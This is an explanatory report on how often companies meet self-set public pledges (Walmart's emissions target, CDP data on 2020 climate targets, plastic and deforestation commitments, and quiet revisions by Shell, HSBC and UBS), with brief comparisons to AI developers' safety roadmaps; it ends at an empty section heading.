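# Self-Graded Corporate Pledges: How Often They Are Kept and What Makes Them Credible

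## What is a self-graded pledge, and what would make one credible?

A self-graded pledge is a public goal that a company sets for itself, with the company also judging whether it has met the goal. Companies have made such pledges about greenhouse gas emissions, packaging, waste and staff training, and more recently about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most are voluntary. The company picks the goal, collects the data and announces the result, so outsiders who want to know how a pledge turned out usually have to start with what the company chose to publish.

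### The parts of a pledge

In 2020, Walmart made a fairly typical pledge to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased electricity to 35% below 2015 levels by 2025. The details below come from its yearly environmental, social and governance report, *Delivering Shared Value FY2025 ESG Report*.

| Part | Walmart's pledge |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Lower greenhouse gas emissions, on the way to zero by 2040 |
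| Metric | Total tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, not tonnes per dollar of sales |
| Baseline | Emissions in 2015, about 19.1 million tonnes |
| Scope | Own operations and purchased electricity, but not suppliers or customers |
| Deadline | 2025 |
| Grader | Walmart, with an outside check on the emissions data |
| What follows a miss | Nothing stated |

Each of these choices can turn the same performance from a failure into a success. According to ESG Today's *Walmart Sets New SBTi-Approved Emissions Reduction Target*, Walmart's emissions in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 were 24.6% below the baseline, short of the 35% it had pledged. Per dollar of revenue they had fallen by 53.7%, so Walmart would have easily met a 35% pledge measured that way. Scope matters even more. By the figures in Trellis' *Walmart delivers mixed results on mid-decade sustainability goals*, the pledge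 covered 14.4 million tonnes that year, about 2% of a total that includes an estimated 635 million tonnes from Walmart's suppliers and customers.

The pledge named no consequence for a miss, so Walmart decided what happened next. Bloomberg Law's *Walmart Says to Miss Climate Targets as Green Challenges Mount* (2024) reported that the company warned in December 2024 that it would reach its 2025 and 2030 targets late. In July 2026, Walmart announced a new target, a 28% cut by fiscal year 2031. The new baseline is fiscal year 2025 instead of 2015, which makes the old and new targets hard to compare. Measured from 2015, the new target is a cut of about 41%. The old pledge had called for 65% by 2030, and fiscal year 2031 ends only a month after 2030 does. Because the new baseline is fiscal year 2025, the 7.5% cut Walmart made in fiscal year 2026 already counted towards the 28% when it announced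 the target.

### Aspirations, targets, commitments and duties

People often use "aspiration", "target", "commitment" and "legal duty" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. An aspiration is a direction or a distant end state, such as Walmart's aim of zero emissions by 2040. A target adds a metric, a baseline, a scope and a deadline, so the company can fail to meet it. With a commitment, in the strict sense, the company also loses something if it fails, such as money or a contract. With a legal duty, outsiders set the requirement and judge the result.

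Companies' own wording is a poor guide to which of these they have made. *Emission Impossible*, Tonello's summary of research by the business group The Conference Board, separates ambitions from targets much as above but defines targets as "time-bound commitments". Walmart blurs the terms further in its fine print, where it lists "commit" and "will" alongside "hope" and "aspire" as signs of a forward-looking statement. It claims the protection that US securities law gives such statements and says it can give no assurance of achieving any goal or commitment, so very little in the 35% pledge would be legally enforceable.

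The legal duties Tonello describes concern disclosure. California and European rules require large companies to report their emissions and, increasingly, to have someone check the data. A company can therefore be required to publish accurate emissions figures without being required to cut its emissions.

### Climate terms, and two kinds of outside check

The GHG Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules for greenhouse gases, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Its *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines scope 1 as emissions from operations that the company owns or controls. For Walmart, these include emissions from truck fuel and leaking refrigerants. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from making the goods on the shelves to generating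 the power that customers use to run them. Companies can calculate scope 2 using either the average emissions of the local grid (the location-based method) or a figure that reflects their own contracts for renewable power (the market-based method). Walmart's pledge used the market-based figure.

A net-zero target is a promise to cut emissions deeply by a stated year and balance the rest by removing greenhouse gases from the atmosphere. Definitions differ on how deep the cuts must be. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary of the June 2026 standard from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), puts the expected remainder at 10% or less of a company's total emissions, in 2050 or sooner.

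SBTi is the main body that checks corporate climate targets against climate science. SBTi (2026) describes itself as a UK charity with a subsidiary that hosts its validation services. One of its partners, CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), sends companies questionnaires about their emissions and targets, and researchers draw heavily on the answers.

Validation is an outside check, made when a company sets a target, that the target meets a standard. Assurance is an outside check that reported data and calculations are sound. Neither determines whether the company kept its word. Tonello notes that a company can have assured data and still be off track. Walmart had both validation and assurance but missed its 35% target. SBTi had approved the target as consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and a third party gave limited assurance (the lighter of the two usual levels) over the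 scope 1 and 2 figures. The assurance was useful because it gave some confidence in the 24.6% figure. Without it, an outsider could not be sure of the size of the miss.

AI developers publish two kinds of document that resemble these pledges. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A safety roadmap is a list of dated goals for future safety work, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets the roadmap's goals, can change them, and reports on whether it has met them.

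### Two meanings of "credible"

Calling a pledge credible can mean that it makes the promised outcome more likely, or that outsiders can rely on the company's own grade to learn what happened. A pledge can be credible in one sense but not the other.

In January 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon than it emits (Microsoft, 2020). Six years later, Endicott (2026) reported in *What Microsoft's raw sustainability numbers tell us about the real AI energy toll* that the company's carbon footprint had risen by 25% in a year, partly because of new data centres and partly because it had stopped buying a controversial kind of credit. Outsiders can see quite well where the pledge stands, and it is further from its goal than it was a year earlier. There is little sign so far that the pledge is bringing the outcome closer, although emissions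 might have grown faster without it.

Walmart's results show the reverse. Its emissions fell by 24.6%, perhaps partly because of the pledge, but the target had been 35%. In *Walmart Publishes FY2026 ESG Report*, McLaughlin (2026), the company's sustainability chief, gave the size of the cut without mentioning that target. In the next sentence, she wrote that renewable sources had supplied 53.3% of Walmart's electricity, "exceeding the company's 2025 renewable electricity target". Walmart's web page *Climate Resilience, Energy, and Emissions* also leaves out the emissions target. Walmart did acknowledge the miss in the full report, according to ESG Today, and McLaughlin told Trellis that "it wasn't quite the goal we originally set but it was good progress". But someone who read only the announcement or the web page would not have learned that Walmart had missed its target.

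The two questions also require different evidence. Answering the question about outcomes means estimating what the company would have done without the pledge, which is hard. For the question about grades, it is enough to compare the pledge's original wording, the final data and the company's statement of the result.

### Why a company would keep its word

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when speaker and listener want similar things, but that it carries less as their interests diverge. With corporate pledges, those interests often diverge widely. A company gains goodwill from promising to cut emissions whether or not it intends to, so the promise alone does little to show whether the company is sincere.

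A costly signal can separate sincere companies from insincere ones, but only if it is harder for the insincere ones to send. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn something from a degree because weaker candidates find it harder to earn. By the same logic, an expensive launch event for a climate pledge is poor evidence of sincerity, since it costs every company about the same. Publishing yearly figures against a fixed baseline is better evidence, because it exposes a company with no plan to years of embarrassment but does almost no harm to one that is on course.

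A signal reveals what a company already intends, while a commitment changes what it will want to do later. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by removing their own options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A company commits itself in a similar way when it links executives' bonuses to a target, sells a bond that costs more to service if the company misses the target, or gives an outsider the power to declare failure.

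A simple inequality connects these ideas. Let *C* be what it costs to keep the pledge and *B* the benefit of keeping it even if nobody is watching, such as lower energy bills. Let *L* be the loss to the company if outsiders learn of a miss, and *q* the probability that they do. A company that weighs only these things keeps its pledge when

*C* < *B* + *qL*

When a pledge is pure cheap talk, *L* is zero, and the company does what it would have done without a pledge. Suppose instead that keeping the pledge costs $10 million more than it saves, and that exposure would cost $50 million. The threat of exposure then gives the company a financial reason to keep the pledge only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. A company that grades itself can partly control that chance through what it measures, what it publishes and how it words the result. The two meanings of credibility are therefore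 linked, because an uninformative grade weakens the company's incentive to keep the pledge.

### The case for soft pledges

Companies don't behave like a single calculating decision-maker, though the inequality models them that way. Much of the case for pledges without penalties depends on this difference.

One argument comes from goal-setting theory, developed by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. According to *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026), the theory holds that difficult but attainable goals improve performance because they direct attention, mobilise effort and keep an organisation focused. These effects don't require a penalty, but they do require feedback, because people adjust their effort when they can see how far they have to go. A company that grades itself too generously therefore loses some of the benefit. Much of the original evidence comes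 from individuals and small teams with well-defined tasks, so it is unclear how far it applies to a multinational's 2050 target.

A public goal can also help people inside a company coordinate. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for its roadmap, because many of its safety goals need work from departments that do not report to each other, and a published goal can act as a "forcing function". The company believes an earlier safety policy worked this way. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, but the mechanism is plausible, since an engineer who needs another team's time can point to a published date.

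A pledge can also leave room to learn. Dietz and Hastreiter describe a company that fixes an end state now and puts off expensive decisions until technology or government policy becomes clearer. This can be rational, but in the early years it looks the same from outside as a purely symbolic pledge. The delay also adds to warming even if the company meets its target on time, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. Harsh penalties raise *L*, but they also make pledging less attractive, so companies may promise less or say nothing. Tonello reports that many companies are already becoming more selective about what they say publicly on climate, even where the underlying work continues.

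Dietz and Hastreiter tested these readings by comparing companies that adopted long-term net-zero targets with similar companies that had not, before and after adoption. They found no large or immediate fall in emissions. Most of their estimates showed a decrease, but they were imprecise. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, often starting shortly before the company formally adopted its target. It is therefore unclear whether preparing a pledge prompted the changes or whether companies that were already changing felt ready to make one.

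### Why climate targets supply most of the evidence

Climate targets are common, and many have already reached their deadlines. Tonello reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. In Dietz and Hastreiter's sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with long-term net-zero commitments rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Most of those commitments are not due for decades, but Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms with earlier, more modest emissions targets that ended in 2020. Climate targets also share a unit, the tonne, and a common set of scopes, so researchers can compare companies' results. Other environmental goals are much rarer. Among the 100 largest US firms in Tonello's data, 82% disclosed targets for scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2025, against 18% for packaging and plastics and 9% for biodiversity.

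Climate pledges are an imperfect comparison for AI safety pledges. Model safety has no standard unit like the tonne, and the goals in Anthropic's roadmap are due within months, so a company has less time to drift from them but also less time to build a track record. Climate pledges are probably easier to self-grade. If outsiders have trouble establishing whether a company met a target in tonnes, they should expect more trouble with a goal to improve security or monitoring.

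## How often do companies meet the targets they set themselves?

Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 reported meeting the target, 88 reported missing it, and 320 stopped mentioning it before the result was due. Among firms that gave a result, 88% reported success. The true success rate across all the firms was probably nearer 72%, because most of the silent firms whose results the researchers could reconstruct had missed their targets.

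### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Companies tend to set targets for round years, so 2020 was the first year in which many expired together. The data come from CDP's yearly questionnaire, in which companies report what each target covers, when it ends and how much of it they have completed. Jiang and colleagues included only targets that covered more than 80% of a firm's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ended more than three years after the baseline. When a firm had several targets of the same kind, they kept the broadest. They left out scope 3 emissions, which companies control less and measure less consistently.

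These rules screen out token pledges. Korean Air had two targets for 2020, one covering 5% of its emissions and the other 94%, and only the broader one entered the sample, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study. The remaining targets called for an average cut of 24%, or about 3% a year. Together the firms emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of scope 1 greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

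The researchers counted a target as achieved if the firm's last report on it showed 100% progress or the status "achieved", even if the firm finished early, as BMW did when it reached its 2020 target in 2017. A target counted as failed if the firm reported in the 2021 questionnaire, which covers 2020, that it had fallen short. A target counted as disappeared if the firm had not achieved it and stopped reporting on it before the 2021 questionnaire. The study excludes firms that left CDP altogether, so all 320 firms in the "disappeared" group were still answering the questionnaire after they stopped mentioning the target.

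Some firms had more than one target. The researchers labelled a firm "failed" if it missed any of them, but "disappeared" only if it had neither met nor missed any target. The 633 firms counted as successes may therefore include some that met one target and stopped reporting on another.

The results varied by sector:

| Sector | Firms | Reported success | Reported a miss | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
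| Health care | 59 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Financials | 127 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Real estate | 51 | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Information technology | 102 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Communication services | 52 | 63% | 2% | 35% |
| Utilities | 51 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| Industrials | 202 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| Consumer staples | 118 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Consumer discretionary | 130 | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Energy | 28 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
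| Materials | 121 | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| All firms | 1,041 | 61% | 8% | 31% |

Success was most common in sectors that emit relatively little, such as health care and finance. A bank can meet a scope 1 and 2 target largely by changing how it powers its offices, while a cement maker has to change how it makes cement. Reported misses can be misleading on their own. In the energy sector, only two of 28 firms reported a miss, slightly better than average, but 11 stopped reporting on their targets.

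Scrutiny seems to matter too. Firms in countries with more press freedom were less likely to fail or go silent. Firms that received more media coverage on greenhouse gases also succeeded more often and went silent less often. Press coverage may have caused these better results, but heavily covered firms probably also tend to be large and have more money to spend on cutting emissions, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

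Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure reported success less often than firms elsewhere (57% against 71%) and went silent more often (34% against 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may drop a target rather than admit they missed it. Firms in less regulated countries may also have overstated their success. The laws did not necessarily require companies to report on their emissions targets, so the result is weak evidence about laws that do.

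### How many silent firms missed their targets?

Some of the silent firms still reported their emissions to CDP, so the researchers could check them. They checked only absolute targets, which limit total tonnes. Intensity targets limit emissions per unit of something else, such as sales or output, and the researchers did not have those figures for 2020. Of the firms they checked, 63.2% would have missed their targets. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the number checked as 117, so about 74 firms missed.

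Applying that rate to all 320 silent firms gives an estimate for the whole group:

Hidden misses: 320 × 0.632 ≈ 202

All misses: 88 + 202 = 290

Share of firms that missed: 290 ÷ 1,041 ≈ 28%

The estimated miss rate is more than three times the 8.5% that firms reported. A firm that reported no result had a 63% chance of having missed its target, compared with 12% for a firm that reported one. On these figures, firms disclosed to CDP about 30% of their misses and 84% of their successes.

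The 28% overall miss rate depends on several assumptions, including that the 203 silent firms the researchers did not check missed their targets as often as the 117 they did check. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 203 missed, to 35%, if all did. Intensity targets are usually easier for growing companies to meet, as Walmart's figures showed, so the true rate may be somewhat below 28%.

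A bigger uncertainty is whether the 633 reported successes were real. If one in ten was actually a miss, the miss rate would rise to about 34%. Firms that reported success cut their emissions by about 3 percentage points a year more than firms that reported a miss, after allowing for industry and year, which is some reason to trust the reports. But the emissions figures also come from the firms themselves.

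Companies that miss a target may still have cut their emissions. As a group, the silent firms had cut emissions about as fast as the successful ones, although they were more often behind schedule. Some had replaced the old target with a later one. Hyundai Motor, for instance, moved its target year from 2020 to 2030 and 2050, saying it wanted to match government goals and the Paris Agreement. Finnair, by contrast, seems to have given up. It had promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020, but in 2019 it was 54% of the way there and called the target unreachable. It then gave no result for 2020.

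The pandemic explains little of the silence, because only 15% of the silent firms dropped their targets in 2020. It may have inflated the success rate, though, since many companies emitted less that year simply because they did less business. Firms with 2020 targets were also larger and had better environmental records than other firms that reported to CDP. The success rate among companies in general is therefore probably below 72%.

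### Which targets do companies meet?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies missed their targets because they had promised too much, and found no association between how ambitious a target was and whether it was missed.

In an earlier study that also used CDP data, *The effect of target difficulty on target completion*, Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) similarly found that firms with more difficult carbon targets completed a larger share of them. This fits the goal-setting theory described earlier. The association was weaker in firms that offered staff money for meeting climate goals, which suggests that bonuses may not always help.

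Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019), in *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, studied companies' emissions instead of whether they met their targets. Having a target made no overall difference to a company's emissions. But emissions fell significantly at companies whose targets were more ambitious, ran for longer or were absolute instead of intensity-based. The researchers argue that these features help distinguish companies that intend to act from those that mainly want to look good.

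None of these studies shows that a company could improve its results just by raising its target. Companies that already have a plan and a budget can promise more, so an ambitious target may be a sign of preparation rather than a cause of success. Outsiders can still use that sign to judge a pledge. An easy target is no more likely to be met than an ambitious one, and a long deadline is not necessarily an evasion, although it delays any check on the result.

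The findings also apply only to the range of targets in these studies. A cut of 3% a year is very different from a promise to eliminate something, and two other groups of expired pledges had much worse results.

### Deforestation and plastic packaging

In 2010, the board of the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry group of large retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Members were to change how they bought palm oil, soy, beef, and paper and pulp. They missed the goal, and in 2020 the forum started a new coalition with a smaller group of members.

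It is much harder to say how individual members did. The pledge was collective, with no baseline for each company and no agreed way to measure a company's share of the result. Because the target was "net", companies could also count newly planted trees against cleared forest. In 2019, the campaign group Greenpeace asked more than 50 companies to show their progress by naming their suppliers. Only a handful did, and Greenpeace linked all of these companies to traders or producers involved in forest destruction. Greenpeace was campaigning against the companies, but any that had better data could have published it in response.

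The record on plastic packaging is much clearer. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a UK charity, launched its Global Commitment in 2018 with the UN Environment Programme. Companies that make or use about 20% of the world's plastic packaging signed up to targets for 2025. According to Packaging Dive (2025), they promised to make their packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, remove problematic plastics, use more recycled material and increase reuse. The foundation published results every year for the group and for each company.

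The misses were foreseeable from those yearly results. Sustainable Investor's *Progress on Plastics Misses 2025 Goals* cites the foundation's 2022 report, in which 65.4% of packaging was reusable, recyclable or compostable, against a target of 100%. The foundation said then, three years before the deadline, that most organisations would "almost certainly" miss the target.

Signatories also fell short on recycled content. The group's target was 26% by 2025, according to Recycling Today. Resource's *Halfway there* (2025) reports that the share rose from 4.6% in 2018 to 15.9% in 2024. In the final results, published in the Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion*, brands and retailers had quadrupled their share between 2018 and 2025. That implies they reached about 18%, achieving roughly two-thirds of the planned increase.

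The commitment may still have helped reduce plastic use. Over the same seven years, brands and retailers that signed it cut their use of virgin (newly made) plastic by 13%, while the market as a whole increased its use by 16%. Part of that gap probably exists because companies already planning to cut plastic were more likely to sign. The foundation also has an interest in showing that its programme works. Some companies also met their own goals. SC Johnson, for example, beat its 2025 target for virgin plastic, according to Resource Recycling (2025).

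Two differences probably explain why these pledges did worse than the 2020 climate targets. Goals of zero deforestation or 100% recyclable packaging allow no exceptions for the hardest cases, such as small sachets made of flexible plastic. They also depend on other people. A company can buy renewable electricity for its own buildings, but it can't build a recycling system in every country where it sells shampoo or watch every farm that grows its soy.

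For the Global Commitment's next phase, which runs to 2030, the foundation has made cutting virgin plastic the main goal for brands and retailers. But signatories now "independently set their own goals" and report on them individually, according to *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* (Rachal, 2026). This may produce goals that companies can meet, but it will also make success rates harder to interpret, because a company can raise its chance of success by choosing an easier goal.

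### Climate targets that ended in 2025

Many more climate targets expired in 2025, but nobody appears to have published a count of the results like the one for 2020. BSR (2026), a sustainability organisation that works with companies, calls 2025 the end of the first full cycle of corporate climate commitments. It reports many companies made significant progress and some fell short, but gives no numbers for either group.

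A full count could take a while. CDP gave investors the 2020 results in October 2021, and Jiang and colleagues released the first version of their study more than two years later. For now, the evidence consists of individual cases such as Walmart's miss, and journalists are more likely to write about well-known companies that are in trouble.

Any count will also need to start from the targets companies originally set, because companies often change a target well before its deadline. Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* lists several that did so in 2025. HSBC delayed the net-zero date for its own operations by two decades, to 2050. PepsiCo weakened its 2030 goals and delayed its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050. If researchers look only at the targets still in force in 2030, PepsiCo's original goals will not count as misses.

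### Are companies on track for their current targets?

Two reports from 2026 give very different impressions of companies' progress on emissions targets. Tonello (2026), using The Conference Board's data, found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets had flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. PwC (2026), a professional services firm, found that 69% of companies were on track for their scope 1 and 2 targets, up from 67% a year earlier and 65% the year before that.

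| | Conference Board data in Tonello | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | S&P 500 firms with a target for that scope | About 3,000 firms worldwide that report to CDP |
| Test | Emissions fell between 2021 and 2025 | Emissions are on or below a straight line from baseline to target |
| Passed on scope 1 | 42% | 46% |
| Passed on scope 2 | 60% | Not given separately |
| Passed on scopes 1 and 2 together | Not given | 69% |
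| Passed on scope 3 | 38% | 56% |

Much of the disagreement disappears for scope 1 alone, where fewer than half of companies pass either test. The 69% depends heavily on scope 2, where companies can make quick progress by buying renewable electricity or certificates for it. PwC used market-based scope 2 figures, which count those purchases. Among S&P 500 companies, median market-based emissions fell by about 59% between 2021 and 2025, while median location-based emissions fell by about 39%.

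The two tests also use different starting points. Suppose a company promised to halve its emissions between 2015 and 2030. Cutting by the same amount each year would mean a one-third cut by 2025. If the company cut 35% by 2021 and nothing afterwards, it would be on track by PwC's test, but The Conference Board would count its emissions as flat. If it instead cut only 10% in total, all of it since 2021, it would be behind by PwC's test, but The Conference Board would count its emissions as falling. PwC's test is a closer measure of whether companies will keep their promises, while The Conference Board's better shows whether they are still making progress.

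The results also depend on which companies are included. PwC's sample is global, includes many smaller firms and leaves out financial companies. Their targets also vary widely in quality. Only about a third of the roughly 500 North American companies in the sample had targets validated by SBTi, according to Trellis' *PwC says more companies are on track to hit emissions goals* (2026). A company can be on track for an easy target while doing far less than climate science calls for. Researchers at the consulting firm Accenture tested the world's 4,000 largest companies against net zero by 2050 for scopes 1 and 2, regardless of the companies' own targets, and found that only 16% were on track. Those companies produced 4% of the group's emissions.

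PwC's figure may also overstate companies' progress because companies can revise their targets. A company that lowers its target can move from off track to on track without cutting any emissions, and one that drops its target no longer counts as off track. PwC found that 18% of companies had reduced their ambitions in the past year, although 23% had increased them.

Even a fair on-track figure is a limited guide to whether a target will be met. Among the eventual failures in the 2020 group, the share behind schedule jumped in 2019, one year before the deadline. Straight-line projections can also understate the progress of companies whose biggest cuts will come late, for example when they replace a furnace or a fleet of lorries. Only 24% of the sustainability executives The Conference Board polled were confident about most of their targets.

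### When growth overtakes a target

Emissions have risen at some of the largest technology companies despite their pledges to cut them. In 2021, Google pledged to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, but in 2024 it reported that they had risen by 48%. According to Tonello, its electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025 as it built more data centres for AI. Amazon has promised net-zero emissions by 2040, but its scope 2 emissions rose by 34%, with data centres again a major cause. New data centres also account for part of the rise in Microsoft's footprint described earlier.

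A company's emissions from electricity equal the amount it uses multiplied by the emissions per unit. If it uses 37% more electricity, emissions per unit must fall by 27% to keep the total level, because 1 ÷ 1.37 is about 0.73. If its use grew by 37% a year for three years, it would be using about 2.6 times as much electricity, and emissions per unit would have to be 61% lower to keep the total at its original level.

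Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not typical of the technology industry. Trellis points out that technology companies in PwC's data are ahead of schedule on average, and few of them build data centres on a similar scale. A year of rising emissions does not prove that any of the three will miss a target for 2030 or 2040, but each year of growth means they must make larger cuts in the years that remain.

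When demand for AI took off, the pledges stayed as ambitious but became more expensive to keep. Keeping emissions down now meant finding far more clean power or giving up some very profitable growth, so *C* in the inequality from the previous section rose sharply. Unless the harm from publicly missing a pledge rises just as fast, a company that fully intended to keep its pledge when it made it can later find that it loses less by breaking it.

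## How do companies change or drop a pledge without saying so?

A company that no longer wants to pay for a pledge can change it before the deadline instead of reporting a miss. Often this is a quiet revision, meaning a change that the company does not announce as one or that readers will have trouble finding.

The Net Zero Tracker, a research partnership, records the climate targets of countries, regions, cities and companies. Its data lead, Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, described six cases from its database:

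| Company | What it changed | Where the tracker found the change | The company's word for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Lowered its 2030 cut in carbon intensity from 20% to 15–20% and dropped its 45% cut for 2035 | Page 49 of a report, next to the old targets | "Retire" (for 2035) |
| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | The last of five points in a news report | "Withdraw" |
| UBS | Moved its net-zero date from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of its sustainability report | "Replaced" |
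| Wells Fargo | Dropped its scope 3 targets | A drop-down section of a web page | "Discontinued" |
| HSBC | Moved its net-zero date for operations, travel and supply chain from 2030 to 2050 | A web page | "Revisited" |
| Volvo Cars | Lowered its 2030 emissions cut from 75% to 65–75% | A press release | "Adjustment" |

### Six ways to revise a pledge

Tractor Supply, a US retail chain, withdrew its targets outright. Companies also have at least six less direct methods.

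Companies can let a target lapse, as Finnair did. Columbia News Service found no mention of the airline's 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived. Finnair had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Someone reading those statements would have seen more ambitious targets and no sign that the company had fallen behind on its last one.

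The Swiss bank UBS had promised net-zero scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2025, but its *Sustainability Report 2024* replaced that target with one for 2035. The report gives the old date and the reasons for the change. But on the next page, UBS calls the new target "more ambitious" because the SBTi method it followed allows until 2050. This misled at least one website, GreenTech Lead, whose *UBS strengthens sustainability leadership with $7.1 trillion ESG integration* reported that the bank had brought its target forward by 15 years, when it had delayed it by ten.

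Volvo Cars replaced a single target with a range. In late 2023, under the heading *We're doubling down on climate action*, it promised to cut emissions per car by 75% between 2018 and 2030. Less than a year later, it announced that it was "updating its ambitions" to 65–75%. The company can now meet its target with a 65% cut, though the change looks small because the range still includes 75%. A 65% cut would leave 35% of the original emissions per car instead of 25%, which is 40% more. Volvo also lowered its 2025 target from 40% to 30–35%, according to Just Auto's *Volvo Cars dials back all electric aim*.

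When a pledge gives a range, a company can usually claim success by reaching the bottom of it. Shell aimed to cut its carbon intensity by 6–8% by 2023, and announced that it had met the target with a cut of 6.3%.

In February 2025, Wells Fargo narrowed its climate pledge by dropping its targets for financed emissions, the emissions of the companies it funds. It kept its 2050 goal for emissions from its own operations, but these are probably a small share of the total. At HSBC, for comparison, operations and supply chain together produce only about 3% of the emissions the bank reports, according to its *Sustainability FAQs*.

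HSBC (2025) switched from measuring the emissions of the airlines it finances per passenger-kilometre to measuring them per tonne-kilometre, which also counts cargo. This is sensible, since most airlines carry both passengers and cargo. However, HSBC also moved the baseline from 2019 to 2023 and turned the target into a range. The update lists the new target, 709–776 tonnes per million tonne-kilometres, without the figure it replaced, so readers can't compare the two directly. The new target is probably weaker, because its upper end fits a scenario with 1.7°C of warming, while HSBC based its original targets on a 1.5°C scenario.

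HSBC also softened its wording. After moving its net-zero date for operations and supply chain to 2050, it says only that it "expect[s]" to cut these emissions by around 40% by 2030. This is a forecast, so a cut of 30% would not break a promise. HSBC writes on its FAQ page that it has "revised [its] ambition" but doesn't give the old date. Its page *Net zero in our operations* gives the 2050 aim with no sign of an earlier one.

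### How quiet were these changes?

Some of the six companies were more open than the table suggests. Shell also put its weaker 2030 target in the chief executive's introduction to *Energy Transition Strategy 2024* (2024) and in the body of its press release (Shell, 2024). But the press release begins with three favourable points and does not mention the abandoned 45% target for 2035.

Journalists noticed the changes anyway. Fortune's *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (2024) covered both of Shell's changes on the day the company published them. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo ditches net zero targets vilified by Trump administration* (2025) reported the bank's dropped targets just as quickly. HSBC explained its new date in its annual report and online, according to Zawya's *HSBC pushes back ESG goal by 20 years*.

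A change can therefore be hard to find in a company's documents and still make the news, at least when the company is as closely watched as Shell or a large bank. Smaller companies can probably change more without being noticed. The six cases can't show how often this happens, because the tracker's database would not include a revision that nobody noticed. The 2020 climate targets give a better idea, because researchers started from a full list of them.

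### Where companies admit a miss

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the 88 firms that told CDP they had missed a 2020 target also admitted this in their sustainability reports, which are aimed at a wider audience. They found reports for 78 of the 88:

| What the sustainability report contained | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit admission, with words such as "failed" or "missed" | 16 | 21% |
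| An acknowledgement in less direct terms | 10 | 13% |
| No acknowledgement | 52 | 67% |

In their working paper, Jiang and colleagues counted a report as an acknowledgement if it merely showed that the firm had not fully achieved the target. Two-thirds of the reports did not show even that.

These firms had already reported the result to CDP, but CDP's data is hard for the public to use. Columbia News Service reports that CDP has removed a search function that gave the public limited access to company responses, although it still licenses the data to academics. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the firms whose targets disappeared. A company can therefore admit in the questionnaire that it missed a target without its customers and employees finding out.

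Jiang and colleagues also looked for press releases about the results and found 12, all announcing successes. The lack of releases from the 88 firms that reported a miss is weak evidence of selective reporting, because only 2% of the 633 successful firms issued one. At that rate, the 88 firms would have issued only one or two. The evidence is stronger if the 320 silent firms are included, since the same rate would then have produced about eight releases from the two groups together. More firms, 23, had issued a release when they first set their targets.

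The researchers did not read the sustainability reports of the 320 silent firms. Some of those firms may have explained there what happened to the targets they stopped reporting to CDP.

### Fewer reports to check

Sustainability reports are also becoming less common among large US companies. *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 540 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2020. The share publishing a report fell by 6.8 percentage points in 2025, the first fall in four years of tracking. The share disclosing scope 1 emissions fell from 83% to 74%, and the share disclosing scope 2 emissions from 81% to 73%.

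Delmas and colleagues think the most likely cause is political, because climate disclosure became more contentious in the United States during 2024 and 2025, but they did not test this explanation. They also describe "greenhushing", where a company continues its climate work but stops publicising it. This practice may be recent or mainly American. In December 2024, Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* cited a review of more than 70 corporate climate strategies that had found no sign of it.

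A company may stop reporting without dropping its pledges. Ingka, the largest IKEA franchisee, left most of its scope 3 data out of its latest report because a key supplier was rebuilding its emissions systems. Ingka explained the gap and confirmed that it was temporary. Without such an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has paused its reporting or abandoned its pledges. They also lose the report where they would normally look for missed or altered targets.

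### When a change is a correction

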